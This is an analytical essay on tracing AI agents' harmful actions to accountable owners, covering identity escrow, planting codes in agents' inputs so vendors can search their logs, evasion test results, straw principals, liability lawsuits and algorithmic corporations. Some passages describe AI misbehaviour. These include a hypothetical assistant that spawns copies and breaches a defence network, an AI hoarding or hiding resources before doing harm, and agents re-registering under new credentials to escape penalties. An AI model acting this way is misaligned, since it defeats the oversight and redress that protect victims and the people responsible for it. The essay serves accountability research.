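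Their argument is reasonable, but they are inconsistent about which victims the system should serve. They justify tracing by the need for legal remedies in cases such as fraud, injury and breach of contract. Yet they also give civil disputes, which include breach of contract claims, as an example of how tracing powers might expand beyond their original purpose. If the system excludes such claims, binding does little for most people who lose money to an agent. If it includes them, tracing will become routine, and the weak auditing will matter much more.

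Forwarding claims would ease the conflict. The Center could probably pass the buyer's claim to Mei through her account without knowing who she is, and suspend her agents' credentials if she ignored a court's judgment. Account holders would need a fair way to appeal, but this approach would give victims with small claims some leverage and reserve unmasking for serious cases.

### Launch and the June 2026 standards

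He and colleagues planned a public launch for the third quarter of 2026. There seems to be no public report that the system has opened, and no figures on how many agents people have linked or how often authorities have traced one. They promised to report these numbers as they become available, within the limits of government secrecy and perhaps only as ranges. They also said they would not treat zero traces as a success, since it could just as well mean that few people use the system. So far, the evidence is only that the designers built the system and tested it internally.

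China's national standards for agents are easy to confuse with this system. The State Administration for Market Regulation released them on 26 June to create a unified framework for managing agents' identities (Cao, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*, 2026). The seven standards also cover how agents describe themselves, find each other and use tools. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes them as guiding technical documents and lists weak traceability among the problems they address. In July, officials issued the first 2,000 or so identity codes to agents in key industries (每经网, *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*, 2026).

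None of these reports connects the codes to the two-agency system. The institutions overlap, since the same regulator runs the register that the system uses to check companies. CNNIC, which issues the agents' addresses, also launched a trust platform for agents in October with Alibaba Cloud and others, according to IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026). The platform builds on internet domain names and security certificates, and the report mentions neither the State Information Center nor the police ministry. An identity code on a Chinese agent therefore does not show who could identify its owner, or how.

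### When escrow is defensible

He and colleagues set three conditions for a government considering escrow: the agent's actions should have legal consequences, companies should threaten the person's privacy more than the state does, and courts should credibly constrain whoever can trace agents. They advise against deploying escrow at all if the courts don't provide that constraint. Where the state is the greater threat, they would let people hold their own credentials and decide what to reveal. But a person could then reveal nothing, and an agent that makes thousands of decisions can't ask its user about each one.

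An advantage of the test is that it gives different results for different uses. Selling a camera has legal consequences, but comparing flight prices doesn't. The nurse's report might also have legal consequences, but if the state runs her hospital, she has reason to fear the state, and escrow would allow it to obtain her name.

The paper does not say whether China passes. It states that Chinese authorities can compel both agencies, but does not address whether Chinese courts constrain those authorities or whether companies or the state pose the greater threat, because its writers consider that legal analysis beyond their expertise. Their restraint is understandable, since they work for the system's operators. The paper therefore shows that such a system can be built but leaves open whether anyone should use it.

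The first author has been less reserved about the state's role. When he launched RealDID, an earlier identity scheme for people, he said that authenticating users is necessarily a government function and that people everywhere need a government ID to board a plane, according to South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*. This is a fair argument for letting the state check identities, but a weaker one for the tracing power. A passport check records one journey, while the records that services keep of an agent's calls could let an investigator reconstruct months of its owner's life.

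The test also affects trade. He and colleagues argue that a country with strong courts must refuse tracing requests from a country without them unless the requests meet the first country's legal standards. They predict that the agent economy will split between these two groups of countries. Countries have no agreements yet on recognising each other's agent identities, so a buyer in Hamburg who lost money to Mei's agent would depend on the Chinese authorities choosing to help.

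## How to trace a harmful action to someone who can answer for it

The buyer who lost money to Mei's agent could rely on the marketplace's record of which agent made the sale, but many victims will have only a message, a phone call or a line in a server log. Before they can be compensated, somebody has to connect the action to an agent, the agent to an account or credential, the account or credential to a legal person, and that person to responsibility for the harm. According to He and colleagues, no other safeguard can replace this chain when an action has legal consequences. Monitoring can show everything an agent did without identifying a defendant, a bad reputation doesn't compensate anyone, and preventive measures sometimes fail.

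Suppose Amina pays €300 through a messaging app for concert tickets that don't exist. An AI agent wrote every message she received and is having similar conversations with hundreds of other buyers.

| Link | What could establish it | How it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Action to agent | A signature on the messages, or the app's log | A person wrote the messages, or a thief used the agent's key |
| Agent to account or credential | A credential, or the model vendor's logs | The agent carries no credential, and nobody knows which vendor it uses |
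| Account to legal person | An identity check | The owner gave a throwaway e-mail address, or the account is stolen |
| Legal person to responsibility | Evidence of who gave the instructions, and a court's judgment | The person lent their name to someone else, isn't at fault, or has no money |

A single break in the trace can leave Amina without her €300. A partial trace can still help other people, because a vendor can close an account without knowing who owns it.

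### Tracing an agent that carries no credential

A credential would cover the first two links, but a scammer has no reason to use one. Without it, Amina can see the agent's messages but not the account behind them, while the vendor can see the account but doesn't know which of its many conversations is the fraud. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to match the messages to the account. The paper accepts that investigators can already do this case by case, using platform records, payment trails and court orders, but warns that agents will cause incidents faster than anyone can investigate them this way.

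Amina reports the fraud to an authorised party, such as the police or the app's abuse team, which takes over her side of the chat and mentions an invented order number in its next reply. The agent has to pass that reply to its model to answer it, so the number ends up in the vendor's log. The investigators note the time and ask each participating vendor to search for the number in sessions active around then. A vendor that finds it can identify the customer's account, then warn or suspend the customer, or preserve the evidence for a court.

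This works even if the agent's owner hasn't registered and doesn't cooperate. The search takes place inside the vendor, so investigators don't see other customers' conversations. But the hospital could use the same technique to expose the nurse from the previous section, by putting a code in its reply to her agent's anonymous message. Chocron and colleagues therefore propose that vendors accept only authorised requests, limit their number and keep records for audit. As with identity escrow, someone still has to decide who counts as authorised.

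The investigators also have to reach the agent, which is easy if it answers messages. If it moves from site to site, they have to guess where it will go next and leave the signal there. A wrong guess produces no evidence, but it doesn't incriminate anyone. The false tip in Philadelphia came from a single visit, so the police would have needed a code on the page beforehand. A website could do this by printing a new reference number on every page it serves.

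Exact codes can be lost or altered in ordinary processing. Speech recognition can mishear a number, and an agent may summarise a long conversation before its model reads it again. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use signals in the meaning or style of a text, such as a caller's mood or the way a page is organised. Any one of these signals is common, so the investigators pick several at random from a longer list and keep the choice secret. The vendor then uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them.

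### What the tests found

The researchers tested three settings. In the first, a language model generated 200,000 twelve-turn conversations of the kind a customer-support or scam agent might have. In the second, a scraping agent read pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. In the third, an agent tried to break into fifteen websites built as practice targets.

Exact codes worked almost perfectly when the operator wasn't trying to evade them. The search recovered every code planted in the conversations and the practice websites. On ordinary web pages, some codes never reached the model because software often removes parts of a page before the model reads it. The best-placed visible codes reached the model more than 60% of the time even when a language model had condensed the page.

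With five signals based on meaning, the results were as follows:

| Setting | Signals required for a match | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions matched by accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Practice websites | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter rule reduces accidental matches but misses more of the sessions it should find. When the vendor required all five signals on web pages, the accidental match rate fell to 2.0% and the detection rate fell to 86.3%. For conversations, requiring six of nine signals gave an accidental match rate of 0.20% and a detection rate of 79.0%.

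The method probably works somewhat less well than these rates suggest. The conversations were synthetic, and the false-match rate for the practice websites comes from only 150 sessions. For both the web pages and the practice websites, the marked texts were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more text to analyze, and the researchers didn't control for this. They also didn't test the method on a vendor's live logs.

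Operators who try to avoid tracing can defeat exact codes. Signals based on meaning hold up better, but unevenly. Against an informed operator, detection under the rules in the table fell to 93.9% for web pages, 71.4% for the practice websites and 19.2% for conversations. In a separate test of conversations with nine signals, detection fell only from 100% to 84.7%, though a rule loose enough to catch every marked conversation probably also produces more false matches. Evasion also cut the hacking agent's success rate by more than half. Tracing therefore looks dependable against careless operators, but much less so against a determined scammer in a short chat like Amina's.

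The computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active at the time, not on the size of the whole archive. In a benchmark with 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, the time to find an exact code grew in proportion to the number of sessions. Searching the text in the tokenised form that vendors already store was about twice as fast as searching it character by character. The benchmark is small, since a large vendor may have millions of sessions running at once, but the work is easy to divide among machines. Searching for signals based on meaning takes more computation because a classifier has to score every session. Chocron and colleagues suggest adapting the lightweight classifiers that vendors already run for safety.

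### Illustration: how many innocent sessions would match?

The expected number of false matches is the number of sessions searched multiplied by the chance that an unrelated session matches. In an invented example, a vendor searches one million sessions, and each signal occurs by chance in one session in ten, independently of the others.

| Rule | Chance of an accidental match | Expected false matches |
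|---|---|---|
| One signal | 1 in 10 | 100,000 |
| Any three of five | about 1 in 117 | 8,560 |
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |

An angry caller is more likely to complain about a refund, so real signals are not fully independent and the measured rates are a better guide. At 1.5%, a search of a million sessions would return 15,000 unrelated ones, and at 0.20% it would return 2,000. Searching for an exact code would return far fewer. There are about 2.2 billion possible codes of six letters and digits, so even if every session contained one, the expected number of false matches would be about 0.0005.

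If the investigators can keep the chat going, they can repeat the search with new signals and keep only the accounts that match both times. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the 2,000 false matches would fall to four, but the right account would match in both rounds only about 62% of the time. The vendor could also compare the remaining logs with the messages Amina received, which should rule out most of the false matches. Until somebody has done that, a match on meaning justifies looking at an account but not suspending it.

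### Where log searches stop

The protocol can't trace an agent that runs its model on its owner's computers, because no vendor has a log to search. Chocron and colleagues defend this limit by noting that even serious attackers have relied on hosted models. They cite an espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly thirty targets. Hosted models are more convenient and usually more capable, but ticket fraud doesn't need the most capable model. If tracing became routine, scammers would have good reason to switch to models they can run themselves.

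Vendors also have to keep logs and search them honestly. A scammer can choose a vendor that does neither, and the protocol does not cover vendors that collude with their customers. Even under legal pressure, a vendor may withhold information, especially when it is itself the suspect. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that California's attorney general alleges OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all the incidents known to it, and answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. No court has ruled on that allegation.

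Finally, tracing an action to an account doesn't always identify the person responsible. Somebody may have opened the account with a throwaway address or bought a stolen login. The account may also belong to an intermediary. The bakery's agent calls the model through the software firm's account, so a search would lead to the firm, which would then have to find the client in its own records. Identity binding complements log searches because a match leads to a name if the vendor has checked its customer's identity. Checking everyone who uses a model would be a heavy burden to impose to catch a few scammers, so checking customers who run agents on a large scale seems more proportionate.

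### Straw principals

Suppose the vendor did check, and the account belongs to a student called Leo. Somebody paid him €100 to pass the identity check and hand over the login. The trace is correct at every step, yet Leo never gave the agent an instruction. Leo is a straw principal, meaning a real, verified person bound to an agent that someone else directs. A "definite" legal person is not always the responsible one, as He et al. acknowledge.

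If 400 buyers lost €300 each, their claims come to €120,000, but Leo has €900 in the bank. He may be able to identify whoever paid him, and the law can punish him for lending his identity. But if the recruiter used a false name and lives abroad, identity binding has added €100 to the cost of a very profitable fraud. Limiting how much business a newly verified person's agents can do would force the recruiter to find more people like Leo, each of them a potential witness.

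Companies can be straw principals too. A supplier may verify that a company exists without learning who controls it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib note in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that many US states let people form a limited liability company without disclosing its owners.

A deposit would help victims recover money even when the name is useless. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings and that capped the owner's liability. In the modern version, an agent would need registered capital or insurance before it could trade. Amina could then recover some money even if nobody found the person who paid Leo. Honest small businesses would also have to tie up money, so the deposit should depend on the size of the transactions.

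### When the name is known but liability is not

Identifying the right party doesn't settle whether it is liable. OpenAI said in July that its models were behind the Hugging Face intrusion. On 16 November, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance. The state wants court orders, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The dispute is over whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and whether it misled the public about them, and a perfect credential on every agent would not have resolved either question. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking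 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

One view is that existing law can already handle such disputes, because it holds whoever deploys an agent responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, cite two cases that support this view. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The same year, a US federal court let a claim proceed that Workday, which sells AI software for screening job applicants, had acted as employers' agent. They add that a company can't escape liability by calling its agent unpredictable. Negligence depends on whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, and published incidents have made it foreseeable that agents will exceed their instructions.

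This is persuasive, but the claimants in both cases knew whom to sue from the start, and Amina doesn't. Blycha and colleagues themselves think courts are too slow for agents that work across many companies. They propose a registry that ties every AI system to a legal person and checks its legal authority when it acts. They leave open whether deployers should be strictly liable, meaning liable even when they have taken reasonable care.

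### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues argue that linking agents to people, which they call "thin" identity, can't be enough, however well it works. They argue that we also need "thick" identity, which means sorting AI systems into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can reward or punish the right one.

In one hypothetical case, someone asks a household assistant to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself and consults models from other companies, and together these agents connect the house to a defence contractor's network. With thin identity, investigators would know which person or company was behind each agent, but not whether the seventeen copies were one actor or seventeen.

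Relying on thin identity has practical problems, because the person at the end of the trace may be abroad, dead, penniless or hard to find. Arbel and colleagues think a deeper problem would remain even if that person were rich and lived next door. People use agents so that they don't have to make every decision, and they can't foresee or monitor everything an agent does. If a Walmart employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee rather than relying on a suit against Walmart, because the employee could most easily have prevented it. Arbel and colleagues want the law to be able to act on AI agents in the same way. To do so, it has to penalise the right unit, since a penalty on one agent won't deter another with different goals.

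Leo shows that the practical obstacles are real, but the deeper argument is weaker than it looks. Making an owner pay compensates the victim even if the owner couldn't have prevented the harm. It also discourages people from using agents for work where the expected damage exceeds the benefit.

### The A-corp

One proposed solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public registry would list its owners and public keys, and a change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it. An AI manager would hold the master key and issue limited permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. Any action signed with one of these keys would count as the A-corp's own, so the company couldn't argue that a sub-agent had exceeded its authority.

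A-corps deal with thin identity directly, because every signed action leads to a company and its registered owners. Thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. An AI needs money and computing power to pursue any goal, and the A-corp holds both. A manager that gives broad permissions to an agent with different goals risks losing these resources, because the agent could spend them or a court could award them to a victim. Managers would therefore share control only with agents whose goals match their own, and A-corps that chose badly would run out of money.

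Arbel and colleagues don't expect enough people to adopt the A-corp voluntarily. A pedestrian can't choose the agent driving the car that hits her, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents that act in public to work through A-corps, and businesses to check the agents' credentials. A business that failed to check might share the liability.

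The authors answer several objections:

- Some critics say that AI systems have no desires or fears for a penalty to work on. The authors reply that an agent only has to change its behaviour when a course of action becomes more costly.
- An AI might behave well until it had gathered enough resources to do serious harm. They answer that it would seek resources anyway, and that a court can at least see and seize what a registered company holds.
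- Successful A-corps might come to control much of the economy. Their reply is that governments can tax and regulate them, and that AI profits might otherwise go to a few technology companies.

The reply about hidden resources is incomplete, because an AI that means to do harm can keep some of its assets outside the company. The penalty also works only if the agent cares what the A-corp can do later, and a single catastrophic act could make that irrelevant. Finally, as the paper acknowledges, the human owner can withdraw the profits, which leaves the AI with less to lose.

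Limited liability is a bigger problem for Amina. The A-corp proposal favours it because it would encourage people to use the form, and notes that courts can hold owners personally liable when a company has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. But she would have to win that argument in court over €300, and if the registered owner were Leo, winning would only put her back where she started. An A-corp without a minimum deposit could leave victims worse off than a rule that makes owners pay.

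On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI a master key to financial, economic and political systems. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, replies that registration, disclosure of owners and revocable credentials would keep such companies under control. It concedes that the Argentine bill lacks these measures. The bill would make a company liable, with its own assets, for harm its agents cause and require it to have "Automatizada" in its name, but it would give victims no way to find out which company an agent belonged to.

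### Returning under new credentials

Penalties on agents are also weak because an agent can escape a bad record by copying itself and obtaining new credentials, while people can't easily change their bodies or their acquaintances. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", whose owners abandon a firm with its debts and carry on under a new name. They suggest tying the agent's identity to a human operator where there is one, attaching a substantial sum of money to each identity, and checking for banned agents that return under new identities. The first measure works only if the operator can't recruit another person like Leo.

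They also doubt that requiring a human sponsor for every agent would be enough. The sponsor may die while the agent keeps earning money to pay for its servers, or may hide behind anonymous companies. For those cases they borrow from maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. The comparison is useful but limited because an agent, unlike a ship, can have several copies. A court that shuts down one copy may leave others running, so the agent's money may be the only thing worth seizing.
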